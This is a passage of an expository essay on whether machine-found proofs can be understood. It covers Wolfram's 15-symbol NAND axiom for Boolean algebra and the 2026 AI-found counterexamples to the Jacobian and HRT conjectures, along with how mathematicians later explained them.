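A group that included William McCune, Robert Veroff, Branden Fitelson and Larry Wos was working on the same equations. According to Veroff (2000), in *Simple Axiom Systems for Boolean Algebra*, they learned of the problem in February 2000 through e-mails with Wolfram, Dana Scott and David Hillman, and Wolfram sent them his 25 candidates. Using a different prover, Otter, they proved that the second axiom works and published this in June 2000. Their 2002 paper covers both axioms. (It gives the first one in mirror image, with the two sides of every dot exchanged, which makes no difference to whether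 it works.)

People have disagreed about who deserves credit. Szudzik (2018) retracted an earlier statement that Veroff, not Wolfram, had proved the result. In *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*, an online discussion that Burris (2025) started, the researcher Bruno Le Floch thought Wolfram had probably found both axioms first, although the other group published much earlier and described its methods well enough for others to reproduce them.

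Wolfram's 2018 essay states that only two of the 25 candidates survived, but at least two more are axioms for logic. A companion web page to the 2002 paper, kept by McCune, Veroff and colleagues, reports that Thomas Hillenbrand proved this with Waldmeister in 2003. Two 2014 papers, *Candidate C2 is a Single Axiom for Boolean Algebra* and *Candidate C5 is a Single Axiom for Boolean Algebra*, give proofs from another prover.

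### Why no shorter axiom works

The proof that nothing shorter can replace these axioms also relied on computers, but people can follow most of it. McCune and colleagues first showed that one side of the equation has to be a single letter, x. Otherwise, an operation that always returns the same value would satisfy it. On the other side, x cannot be the first or last letter, because then an operation that returns its first or second input would satisfy the equation. Their programs then listed the remaining equations with fewer than 15 symbols that are true of NAND. All of them were special cases of eight equations.

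To eliminate those eight, a program found an operation on four values that satisfies them all but is not even commutative. McCune and colleagues printed it as a table of 16 numbers, which looks arbitrary. However, the table has a short description. If we write each of the four values as a pair of bits, the operation is

$$(a, b) \cdot (c, d) = (d, a)$$

All eight equations have the form (y · x) · (x · B) = x, where B is some expression. Let x be (a, b), y be (c, d) and B be (e, f). Then y · x is (b, c), x · B is (f, a), and combining these gives (a, b), which is x. The operation therefore satisfies every equation of this form, whatever B is. This is a small concept in the sense used so far, since one line replaces the table and eight separate checks, and also covers longer equations that the programs never listed.

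### How a prover combines two equations

The proof that the axioms work is a long chain of lemmas, each derived by combining two earlier equations in one of two ways. The steps that McCune and colleagues give for the second axiom are short enough to follow by hand.

The simpler way is plain substitution. At one point the prover has these two lemmas:

$$x \cdot ((((y \cdot x) \cdot (y \cdot x)) \cdot x) \cdot x) = y \cdot x$$

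$$((y \cdot x) \cdot (y \cdot x)) \cdot x = y \cdot x$$

The left side of the second lemma appears inside the first. Replacing it with y · x produces a shorter lemma:

$$x \cdot ((y \cdot x) \cdot x) = y \cdot x$$

The other way is unification, which Wolfram calls bisubstitution. Here neither equation fits into the other until the prover has made both of them more specific. An example is the lemma (x · x) · (y · x) = x, which the prover combines with a second copy of itself:

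1. Rename the letters in the second copy, so that it becomes (u · u) · (v · u) = u.
2. Try to use it on the part x · x of the first copy. The two halves of x · x are the same, so the two halves of (u · u) · (v · u) must also be the same. This requires v to be u, and x to be u · u.
3. With these choices, the second copy becomes (u · u) · (u · u) = u, and the first becomes ((u · u) · (u · u)) · (y · (u · u)) = u · u.
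4. Replace (u · u) · (u · u) in the first copy with u. The result is a new lemma, u · (y · (u · u)) = u · u.

The prover derives commutativity a few steps later. It already has x · ((y · x) · x) = y · x from the substitution above. It also shows by another route that the left side equals x · y, so x · y = y · x.

We can check each of these steps in about a minute, but they don't show why the proof uses these particular lemmas out of the many the prover could have derived.

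### The anatomy of the proof

In the version Wolfram analysed in 2025, the proof from his axiom has 307 steps and fills about 30 pages. Much of the difficulty lies in deriving commutativity. Wolfram Science's *Searching for logic [axioms]* reports that adding commutativity to any of the other 23 candidates produces logic, even though some of them are too weak to produce logic on their own. Veroff proved a similar result, so McCune and colleagues only had to derive commutativity to finish their proofs.

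A human result had narrowed the problem for an earlier machine proof in the same way. The Robbins problem asked whether three particular equations are enough for Boolean algebra, and McCune's prover settled it in the 1990s. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how Steve Winker had already shown, without a computer, that the equations are enough if x ∨ y = x for some x and y, which left the prover a much simpler statement to prove.

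Wolfram concentrated on commutativity, which takes 104 steps from his axiom. The prover derives 47 of the lemmas by plain substitution and 54 by unification. The first two levels show how few of the available equations it uses:

| | New lemmas by plain substitution | Of these, used in the proof | New lemmas by unification | Of these, used in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the axiom | 16 | 0 | 24 | 4 |
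| Two steps from the axiom | 5,062 | 0 | 31,431 | 13 |

Later in the search, the prover was keeping just over a million candidate lemmas. Unification is more common early in the proof and tends to produce large lemmas, while plain substitution is more common towards the end and tends to produce smaller ones. This pattern describes only the size of the lemmas.

Wolfram "unrolled" the proof by replacing each use of a lemma with the lemma's own proof, to get a path from p · q to q · p that uses only the axiom. The path has 83,314 steps, 801 times as many as the proof with lemmas. The expressions along it grow to a size of 63,245 just after the midpoint and then shrink back to q · p. There are about $10^{38,070}$ possible expressions of that size. Wolfram's plot of the sizes shows a recursive pattern because the path proves the same lemmas repeatedly, like a program calling its subroutines.

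The lemmas therefore pass the first test of a concept very well, since they shorten the description about 800-fold, to 104 steps, including the proofs of the lemmas themselves, but the shortened proof is still obscure.

### Looking for useful names

Wolfram first thought that the notation might be making the proof hard to read. A proof in NANDs is a little like a computer chip drawn gate by gate, and perhaps larger units would make it readable. He looked for the most common expressions in the lemmas, but found that naming them would do little to shorten or clarify the proof. He also looked for repeated patterns in how the lemmas depend on each other, which might have suggested more powerful rules for deriving them, but the patterns were too diverse.

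Definitions can help a machine find a proof, but they may not help a person understand it. The 2014 proofs for the two additional axioms use defined abbreviations, including one for x · (x · x). In logic this is always 1, so the abbreviation stands for "true", which people already have a word for. Waldmeister also had specialised definitions when it first proved these results.

He next looked for pivotal lemmas, from which many others follow directly. One is commutativity, which is easy to recognise. The others are fairly simple, but he could not match them to anything in the mathematical literature.

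A lemma might also be worth learning if it is useful in many proofs. To find such lemmas, Wolfram had the prover derive 1,341 short theorems about NAND from his axiom. The proofs used about 200,000 lemmas in total, but only about 1,200 different ones, so the average lemma occurred in well over a hundred proofs. Every proof used the same 49 lemmas, among others.

The core lemmas are mostly long ones that the prover derives from the axiom by unification at the beginning of each proof, and the proofs then use them in different ways. When Wolfram gave the prover all 49 core lemmas as extra axioms, it needed only five of them to prove commutativity. The proof fell to 51 lemmas but was no easier to understand. The same prover also started from the same axiom each time, so some of the repetition may reflect how it searches. A lemma would have to recur in proofs from different provers or different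 axioms to pass the second test more convincingly.

A few lemmas do recur in this way. In Wolfram's 2018 study of a thousand NAND theorems, the most popular lemma was a · a = a · ((a · a) · a), which is also an early step in the proof that McCune and colleagues found for the other axiom. Another popular lemma, (a · a) · (b · a) = a, was one of Meredith's axioms decades earlier and is the lemma in the unification example above. It means that "a, or both b and a" is equivalent to a, which textbooks call the absorption law.

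Translating the lemmas like this doesn't explain how they follow from the axiom. A truth table can confirm that every lemma is true of NAND, but it assumes that the dot is NAND, whereas the proof has to derive each lemma from the axiom alone.

### Adding lemmas as axioms

We can also measure how useful a lemma is by giving it to the prover as an extra axiom. In the 2018 study, commutativity often shortened proofs by nearly 100 steps. The law of double negation, (a · a) · (a · a) = a, was much less helpful and made some proofs longer. Even when Wolfram added two useful lemmas at once, many long proofs remained.

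In 2025 Wolfram again tried adding lemmas as axioms, using commutativity and a lemma that occurs in every proof of 200 steps or more. Adding commutativity shortened one theorem's proof from 56 steps to 18. Adding both lemmas shortened it to nine, and the proof no longer used the original axiom directly. But he still found the nine steps "remarkably hard to follow", especially those that used unification.

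This is perhaps the most informative of his experiments, because it shows that a proof can be hard to understand even when its nine steps are few enough to memorise. Part of the difficulty has also moved into the two added lemmas, whose proofs a reader still needs to see why the theorem follows from the axiom.

### What the lemmas are true of

We can ask which operations satisfy each lemma instead of following the symbols. There are 16 possible operations on two truth values, one for each way to fill in the last column of a two-input truth table. Only NAND and NOR satisfy the axiom. Any lemma derived from the axiom must hold for both, but it may also hold for other operations. Commutativity, for example, holds for eight of the 16.

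Wolfram recorded how many of the 16 operations on two values satisfied each lemma, and did the same for operations on three values. He hoped to see the proof gradually change the range of operations it is about, but the sets were complicated and had no obvious relationship to one another. This method can show which laws are stronger than others, but not why the prover takes them in a particular order.

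### Asking language models

Wolfram also tried several language models. When he asked one for a proof from scratch, it typically assumed that the operation was associative, meaning that (a · b) · c = a · (b · c). This is false for NAND, since (0 · 0) · 1 is 0 but 0 · (0 · 1) is 1. Wolfram attributes this to the models having learned from human mathematics, in which operations are often associative and proofs are fairly short.

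When he gave the models the finished proof and asked them to explain it, they wrote a reasonable general introduction and, when pressed for details, eventually repeated the proof. He also asked them to match the lemmas with known theorems, sometimes giving them access to a search system. They often interpreted lemmas that were not in the proof. Occasionally they suggested a link to another area of algebra, such as quandles or Moufang loops, but none of these seemed quite right to him.

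He suggests that this failure may itself be a finding, because the lemmas may lie in areas that no mathematician has seriously explored. That is possible, but a model that invents lemmas is an unreliable source on the literature. The trials also date from January 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what newer models could do.

### The theorems that textbooks name

One of Wolfram's experiments suggests that the concepts people choose in logic are less arbitrary than they may seem. In 2018 he listed the true theorems about "and", "or" and "not" in order of size, and crossed out every theorem that followed from earlier ones. Fourteen remained, and according to Wolfram they are essentially the ones that logic textbooks name. He had expected the choice of named theorems to be largely historical accident.

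The same procedure for NAND leaves six theorems. Commutativity comes first, and others resemble double negation and absorption. So a simple rule that uses no information about human interests selects nearly the same theorems that people have taught for centuries. If the rule worked in other fields, a computer could propose theorems worth naming.

The rule is less useful for explaining a proof. It selects short statements that add information about logic as a whole, whereas an intermediate step in this proof has to help someone get from one particular axiom to commutativity. Many of the lemmas the prover relies on most are long, and the rule would probably cross them out because shorter theorems already imply them. The rule's agreement with textbooks may also have a fairly simple cause. Each surviving theorem adds something the earlier ones do not imply, until together they are enough to derive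 everything else, and textbooks choose their basic laws for much the same purpose.

### Whether there is an explanation to find

Wolfram thinks the theorem probably "just happens to be true". He compares it to cellular automaton patterns that die out after exactly 100 steps, most of which he can't explain. His evidence is that every method he tried failed, that several other provers gave similar proofs, usually slightly longer, and that computational irreducibility is common elsewhere. He adds that almost no possible theorems have short proofs.

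General points like the last two cannot settle the case of a particular proof. Wolfram's failed attempts to explain this one are better evidence, but they mostly look for patterns in the output of one prover. He compares the missing idea to the complex numbers, which mathematicians introduced to find the real solutions of cubic equations and which cancel out at the end. Counting the symbols in a solution that avoided complex numbers would not have revealed them.

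Some evidence also suggests that the proof is longer than necessary. Wolfram tested his prover on the 5,062 lemmas that can be derived from the axiom in two plain substitutions. The prover's proofs most often had four steps, and one had 15. When Wolfram printed an earlier, 343-step version of the full proof in 2002, he wrote that it could quite possibly be shortened considerably.

McCune and colleagues did shorten their proof, by repeatedly blocking certain equations in it and making the prover search for a way around them. Their final proof derives Sheffer's three axioms from the second axiom in 66 steps, only 18 of which are needed to prove commutativity. They suspected that shorter proofs exist. We cannot compare the 18 steps directly with Wolfram's 104, because the axiom is different and provers do not all count steps in the same way. But the shortening shows that the first proof a machine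 finds can be a poor guide to how complicated a theorem is.

People have also made part of this shorter proof more readable. The Lean community's *Minimal Sheffer stroke axioms for Boolean algebra* gives a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It derives commutativity from the axiom in about ten lemmas, closely following Otter's route. It then uses ideas that any logician would recognise, defining "not a" as a · a, saying that a implies b when a · b equals "not a", and deriving the rest of Boolean algebra from the properties of implication. So for this axiom, the second half of the proof has a human explanation, and only the short derivation of commutativity remains obscure.

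General theory explains why logic has a single axiom, but not why one with only 15 symbols is enough. McCune and colleagues cite Padmanabhan and Quackenbush's 1973 method for constructing a single axiom for Boolean algebra and any other theory that meets certain conditions. The resulting axioms can have tens of millions of symbols. Burris adds that almost all operations on a finite set have a single equation from which all their other equations follow.

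A human account may still be possible when an axiom is short or when a machine found the first proof. In 1936, long before automated provers, Jan Łukasiewicz found the shortest single axiom for the part of logic that uses only "if … then". *Investigations into Proof Structures* (2023) describes his 29-step proof, which is organised around the hardest of three target theorems and yields the other two along the way.

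A more recent example comes from the Equational Theories Project, in which Kocsis, Le Floch and colleagues (2025) settled all 22,028,942 possible implications between the 4,694 simplest equations for one operation. One of these implications is that the equation x = (y · x) · ((x · z) · z) can hold only in a collection with a single object. A draft of their paper mentioned that all known proofs of this implication were computer-assisted. *Alternative proofs of E1689⊢E2* (Le Floch, 2025), posted in May 2025, gives a proof that people can read. The initial idea for some of its lemmas came from an automated prover. Terence Tao, a member of the project, agreed that the paper should mention the readable proof. People may also find a readable version of Wolfram's proof, as they did on a larger scale for an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

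However, we should not assume that somebody will find an explanation just because mathematicians usually have. Wolfram points out that the fields mathematicians still consider interesting tend to be those where they found good abstractions, so the historical record is biased. Still, there is only weak evidence that the theorem is inexplicable, rather than just unexplained so far.

It would also help to agree on what counts as a successful explanation. Wolfram considered offering a prize for an explanation, perhaps given as a one-hour video for mathematicians, but could not think of an objective way to judge the entries. The other candidate equations from his search provide an objective test. McCune and colleagues had left 16 of them undecided in 2002, and by the end of 2003 provers had shown that two generate logic and a counterexample had eliminated a third. Someone who understood why a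 15-symbol equation can generate logic should be able to predict which of the remaining 13 do, before a computer finds the answer.

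## The AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, explained afterwards

Wolfram's logic proof has remained unexplained since 2000. In July 2026 an AI model produced a formula in algebra that looked just as arbitrary, but mathematicians worked out most of the reasons behind it within a week.

### The conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are easy to reverse. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has an inverse that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), and this inverse is also a polynomial map.

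Near any point, a polynomial map is almost linear. The table of its partial derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes this linear approximation, and if its determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible near that point. Over the complex numbers, every non-constant polynomial is zero somewhere, so a determinant that is never zero must be constant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse, and the Jacobian conjecture is that every such map does.

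Functions that are not polynomials can be reversible near every point without being reversible overall. For example, the derivative of the exponential function $e^z$ is never zero, but the function has the same value at $z$ and $z + 2\pi i$. The conjecture implies that polynomials cannot behave like this. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, lists the main partial results supporting it. Wang had proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most two in any number of variables, and Moh had proved it for two variables up to degree 100.

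### The map

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three variables. As Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports, he had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. His post on X thanked a friend called Akhil for asking about the conjecture and "fable for working during the world cup final". According to Yates, in *Presenter's Friend*, the counterexample took up the remaining 216 characters. It sends (x, y, z) to these three outputs:

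$$f_1 = (1+xy)\,g$$

$$f_2 = y + 3xg$$

$$f_3 = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Here $g$ stands for a part that the first two outputs share:

$$g = (1+xy)^2 z + y^2(4+3xy)$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point. To show that it has no inverse, we only need two inputs with the same output. One is (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains x or y vanishes there, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, which gives:

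- $g = \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac{13}{2} - \tfrac94 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac{13}{8} - \tfrac98 = \tfrac12$
- $f_1 = -\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = -\tfrac14$
- $f_2 = -\tfrac32 + 3 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0$
- $f_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$

A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives (−1/4, 0, 0). Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged extends the counterexample to every higher dimension. The two-variable conjecture is still open.

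There was never much doubt that the result was correct. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 20 July 2026) uses the proof checker Isabelle to confirm the map's Jacobian determinant, the three points it sends to the same place, and its lack of a polynomial inverse.

### Why the formula looked miraculous

The mathematician Terence Tao described the check as extremely quick but thought the construction, presented as a bare formula, looked like a "massive miracle". His blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) includes a rough count of the difficulties.

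The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have a degree as high as 3 × 6 = 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has $\binom{21}{3} = 1{,}330$ coefficients, and all except the constant must vanish, so there are 1,329 conditions. (Tao's post gives 1,299, which is a slip.) The map's three polynomials of degree seven have $3 \times \binom{10}{3} = 360$ adjustable coefficients. With so many more conditions than adjustable coefficients, we would not expect a solution to exist, and Tao thought a brute-force search would be unlikely to find one.

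This count makes the map look more improbable than it is, because the formula has a symmetry. If we multiply x by a number λ, divide y by λ and divide z by λ², then $f_3$ is multiplied by λ, $f_2$ is divided by λ and $f_1$ is divided by λ². In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen also require each output to be linear in z and to include a term of a particular form among its highest-degree terms. They prove that the symmetry and these two conditions leave exactly the 16 terms in Alpöge's map.

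The symmetry simplifies the determinant too, since it allows only products of xy and x²z. The three outputs have degrees seven, six and four, and z appears at most squared in the determinant, so at most 18 non-constant terms have to cancel. Someone who had guessed the right form would have had 18 equations in 16 unknowns, which a computer can easily try to solve. It is still surprising that a solution exists, and Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues do not explain the coefficients' values.

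### Factoring a cubic

By "digestion" Tao means rewriting a result so that it depends on as few miracles as possible. He starts from multiplication. Take a linear form $L$ and a quadratic form $Q$ in two variables s and t:

$$L = as + bt, \qquad Q = cs^2 + dst + et^2$$

Their product is a cubic form:

$$LQ = ac\,s^3 + (ad+bc)\,s^2t + (ae+bd)\,st^2 + be\,t^3$$

Multiplication therefore turns the five numbers a to e into the four coefficients of the cubic. We cannot reverse this polynomial map, because a typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, $L_1L_2L_3$. Any of them can serve as $L$, with the other two making up $Q$, so the same cubic comes from three different pairs.

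There is also some less interesting ambiguity, since doubling $L$ and halving $Q$ leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes it with the resultant, a standard expression that is zero exactly when $L$ and $Q$ have a root in common:

$$\mathrm{Res}(L,Q) = a^2e - abd + b^2c$$

Multiplying $L$ by λ and dividing $Q$ by λ multiplies the resultant by λ, so each pair with a nonzero resultant has exactly one rescaled version whose resultant is 1. Tao keeps only these versions, so a typical cubic now has exactly three pairs.

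Fixing the resultant at 1 also makes the map reversible near every point. Suppose we know one pair and want to recover a slightly different pair from its product. The roots of the new cubic are close to those of the old one. $L$ and $Q$ had no root in common, so we can still tell which root belongs to $L$, and the resultant then determines the scale. Two nearby pairs therefore cannot have the same product, although distant pairs can.

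The map now has the two properties a counterexample needs, but it starts from a curved four-dimensional set of pairs, which is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore reduces the set by one dimension. He keeps only the pairs for which ad + bc, the coefficient of s²t in the product, equals 1, and uses the other three coefficients as the outputs. A typical cubic of this kind still comes from three pairs.

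It remains to show that this slice is ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise, meaning that polynomial formulas translate between the two in both directions. If a is not zero, we can choose b and c freely, and the two equations determine the rest:

$$d = \frac{1-bc}{a}, \qquad e = \frac{1+abd-b^2c}{a^2}$$

If a is zero, the equations become bc = 1 and b²c = 1. Their only solution is b = c = 1, which leaves d and e free. For every value of a, then, two numbers are free and the solutions form a plane. Tao shows that the planes fit together smoothly around a = 0. In Alpöge's variables, his formulas are:

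- $a = x$
- $b = 1 + xy$
- $c = 1 - \tfrac32 xy - \tfrac12 x^2z$
- $d = \tfrac12\left(y + 3xy^2 + x(1+xy)z\right)$
- $e = (1+xy)^2z + y^2(4+3xy)$

Alpöge's three outputs are, in order, be, 2(ae + bd) and 2ac. These are the remaining coefficients of the cubic, with the last two doubled. The expression 1 + xy appears in the formula because it is a coefficient of $L$, and the shared part $g$ is the coefficient e of $Q$.

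The three colliding points are no longer mysterious either. Their common output (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which is t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). Each point takes a different factor as $L$:

| Input (x, y, z) | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | (s − t/2)(s + t/2) |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

### The step Tao still called a miracle

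Apart from symmetries, the four-dimensional set has three kinds of slice, and only the kind Tao used is equivalent to ordinary space. He could verify this in coordinates but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. The calculation depends on the coincidence that bc = 1 and b²c = 1 have only one common solution, although a quadratic and a cubic equation can have as many as six.

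A month later van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, published a theorem that covers this step. For a fixed $L$, the statement that the resultant is zero is one linear equation for the coefficients c, d and e of $Q$, and so is the statement that the s²t coefficient is zero:

$$b^2c - abd + a^2e = 0, \qquad bc + ad = 0$$

The slice consists of the pairs that satisfy neither equation, after rescaling. In this setting the theorem reduces to two conditions. The degrees of the two equations in a and b must differ by exactly one, and the equations must be equivalent for exactly one choice of $L$, up to scale. Here the degrees are two and one. The second equation does not contain e, so the two can be equivalent only if a is zero, that is, if $L$ is a multiple of t.

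The theorem also shows why the other slices fail. If we fix the sum of the s³ and t³ coefficients instead, the two equations are never equivalent. If we fix the s³ coefficient alone, the second equation becomes ac = 0, and for a = 0 it no longer restricts $Q$.

This seems to improve on the calculation, because it holds in every dimension from two upwards and states exactly which slices work. But it does not make the result obvious. Van Dobben de Bruyn writes that the surprising part is that these conditions are sufficient, and his proof of this uses a fair amount of algebraic geometry.

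### What the idea predicts

The idea of choosing one factor of a cubic does well on most of the four tests from the introduction, but the first is awkward to apply. Alpöge's formula was short enough for a social media post, and Tao's explanation is much longer. The explanation saves length only when we count everything it covers.

For example, we can use it to find new collisions. The cubic s²t + st² is the product of t, s and s + t. If we take each factor in turn as $L$, rescale so that the resultant is 1, and translate back, we get the inputs (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8). All three have the output (0, 2, 0), as anyone can check with the original formula.

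The idea also predicts which outputs the map never produces. If $L$ is a repeated factor of the cubic, it shares a root with $Q$, so the resultant is zero and no rescaling can make it 1. The cube (s + t/3)³ has no other linear factors, so no pair in the slice gives it. Alpöge's map therefore never outputs (1/27, 2/3, 2), which would be hard to guess from the formula alone. Changing the slice is another intervention, and the theorem correctly predicts the result for all three kinds.

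There is also good evidence of recurrence. On 20 July, the day after the announcement, Gallagher published a counterexample for every number of preimages (inputs that produce the same output) from three upwards. David Speyer then gave a second explanation of the map, which Gao describes in detail. It uses the tangent lines of a plane curve. Each input corresponds to a tangent line and a position γ along it, and the output is the point at that position. The map is three-to-one because three tangent lines pass through a typical point.

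The tangent map's determinant is 2γ, which is zero on the curve. To fix this, the construction adds a third variable, then multiplies and divides by suitable powers so that γ cancels and the determinant becomes constant. The divisions must be exact, which restricts the choice of curve. The corresponding inputs now escape to infinity where two tangent lines would have merged into one.

Tao's and Speyer's explanations look different but have the same core. To find the tangent lines through a point (X, Y), we have to solve

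$$w^3 - 2w^2 + Xw - 2Y = 0$$

so choosing a tangent line again means choosing a root of a cubic, and a repeated root again has no corresponding input.

Gao extended Speyer's idea from curves to higher-dimensional surfaces and found four counterexamples. Two are in four dimensions, with five and ten preimages for a typical output, and two are in five dimensions, with six and twelve. He proved that they are not disguised versions of Alpöge's or Gallagher's maps with extra variables added. Gao's work is better evidence than Gallagher's that the explanation was useful, because Gallagher's family of maps appeared before Tao and Speyer had published their accounts.

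Several mathematicians evidently learned the idea within days, but nobody has compared people who were taught it with people who were not.

### How a person might have found it

Knowing why the map works does not explain how anyone could have found it. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, except that he had used AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen therefore looked for a way a person could have found it.

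An output of a reversible polynomial map can never be a product of two non-constant polynomials. A map that has such an output and a constant non-zero determinant is therefore automatically a counterexample. Van den Essen starts with x + x²y + x³z, which has x as a factor, and looks for two other outputs that are linear in z. The determinant is then quadratic in z. He makes the coefficient of z² vanish, then the coefficient of z, and finally makes what is left a constant. Whenever he has a choice, he takes the simplest option. In the end only one number, λ, is undetermined, and it has to satisfy

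$$9\lambda^2 + 12\lambda + 4 = 0$$

The only solution is λ = −2/3. The resulting map has determinant −1/9 and is Alpöge's map after rescaling the variables.

Every step is elementary, so people could have found the counterexample without AI. But van den Essen already knew the counterexample, and someone who didn't would have had little reason to keep making his choices. He chose his starting polynomial after a colleague, Stefan Maubach, pointed out that Alpöge's third output has a factor. He also admits that he at first thought it too much to hope that a simpler polynomial of this type, x + x²y, could be part of a counterexample, though his final remarks show that it can.

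### A partial explanation of the HRT counterexample

Another AI-found counterexample from the same summer has proved harder to digest. The HRT conjecture, named after Heil, Ramanathan and Topiwala, is about signals. A time-frequency shift delays a signal $f(t)$ by some time $x$ and multiplies it by a pure wave of frequency ω:

$$e^{2\pi i\omega t} f(t-x)$$

Shifted copies of a sine wave can cancel, since delaying the wave by half a period reverses its sign. The conjecture was that shifted copies of a non-zero signal with finite total energy cannot cancel, however we weight them. *Linear dependence of time-frequency shifts of a Schwartz function* (Faulhuber, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) disproved it with 12 shifts of a smooth signal that fades quickly.

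ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Pro, developed the counterexample and the proof strategy in a dialogue with the researchers. The researchers suggested using more shifts when the search got stuck, and later filled many gaps in the proof. At one point the model had written two sentences, both correct, for an argument that takes a subsection and an appendix in full. The researchers also found a mistaken proof and repaired it without changing the overall strategy.

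One part of the construction now has a clear explanation. The proof uses the Zak transform, a standard way to rewrite a signal as a function $F$ on the plane that repeats from one unit square to the next, apart from simple factors. The shifted copies cancel if

$$B(p)\,F(p-\tau) = c\,F(p)$$

at every point $p$, where τ is a fixed step, $c$ is a non-zero number and $B$ depends on the shifts and their weights. If the values of $F$ are single numbers and $F$ is continuous, it has to be zero somewhere. The equation then makes $F$ zero one step further on, then two steps, and so on. These points eventually come as close as we like to every position in the square, so $F$ is zero everywhere and there is no signal. The researchers avoid this by giving $F$ two components, which need not both be zero at the same point. They worked out this reason themselves, while checking whether a simpler version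 was possible.

The first version of the paper relied on a long computer calculation to make exactly 12 shifts work. Tao, who wrote *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, pointed out that the calculation is unnecessary for showing that some finite number of shifts will do. Faulhuber and colleagues then added a separate proof of this weaker result because they thought it made the main ideas clearer, though it does not explain why 12 shifts are enough. Oussa (2026), in *An intrinsically subcritical four-point counterexample to the HRT conjecture*, used the same two-component construction to reduce the number to four, again with the help of a computer. The numerical part of the argument remains opaque.

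### Simplifying proofs that AI wrote

Much of the AI-found mathematics of 2026 consists of proofs and algorithms, which are usually longer than a counterexample. People have simplified some of them, but new results arrive faster than experts can absorb them.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, $n$. 3-SAT is the problem of making each variable true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables, is satisfied. In *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$. The improvement grows very slowly, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ is only about 3.7 for a million variables, but it is enough to refute the hypothesis. Aaronson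 added that people were still struggling to digest the earlier results.

Two papers from November describe how researchers simplified or rebuilt what a model had given them. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an algorithm and a proof that a related problem is hard. The researchers found a simpler way to break up the network, replaced one of the algorithm's subroutines, and connected the hardness proof to earlier work. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) departs further from the AI's version. The researchers had been able to find nearly all of the *k* trees they wanted in a network. GPT-6 Astra suggested that all *k* were possible and gave an approach, and they then developed a proof with a "substantially different structure". The model may have helped them most by showing that a stronger theorem was worth trying to prove.

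These simplifications show that the first AI proof of a theorem, like the first machine proof of a logic axiom, can be more complicated than necessary. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because a shorter proof may still contain no idea that is useful elsewhere. Connecting a result to earlier work is more promising, since it relates the result to concepts people already know.

### Whether a checked proof brings understanding

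Tao published his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample on 21 July, the same day Fortune (2026) wrote that AI was "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". But this counterexample was unusually easy to check and explain, because it is one short formula that anyone can test with pencil and paper, and its structure turned out to involve classical geometry.

Longer results have been harder to check. In August Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere in a paper of nearly 100 pages, which he wrote using Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed with the criticism.

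The physicist Matt Strassler made a broader complaint in an October post collected in *Planet Musings* (2026). OpenAI had just released hundreds of papers in one day, and he found most of them so long and technical that they "seem pretty useless" even if they are correct. There are not enough experts to check them all and turn them into summaries that could help anyone think. He argues that a proof is worth much more if it is efficient as well as correct, and that Richard Feynman is better known than Julian Schwinger partly because Feynman's methods were easier for other physicists to use.

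A proof checker such as Isabelle or Lean can do the checking but can't write the summaries. The Isabelle entry on the Jacobian counterexample establishes that the determinant is −2, that three points collide and that no polynomial inverse exists. Someone could know all of this without ever thinking of factoring a cubic. Certainty still helps people who want an explanation. Van den Essen and Tao could look for reasons without worrying that the map might be wrong, whereas Faulhuber and colleagues had to find the errors in their proof as they went along.

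Understanding may follow easily once a correct proof exists. An anonymous early-career mathematician, also in *Planet Musings*, writes that GPT does "a phenomenal job" of explaining proofs step by step, and has used it this way on many results for more than a year. The writer concludes that mathematicians cannot justify their jobs by giving the best explanations. This is one person's experience, and a step-by-step explanation may not be enough. Each step of the logic proof is easy to explain, but Wolfram still could not see why its theorem is true. The evidence would be more convincing if readers of such explanations went on to solve new problems with what they had learned.

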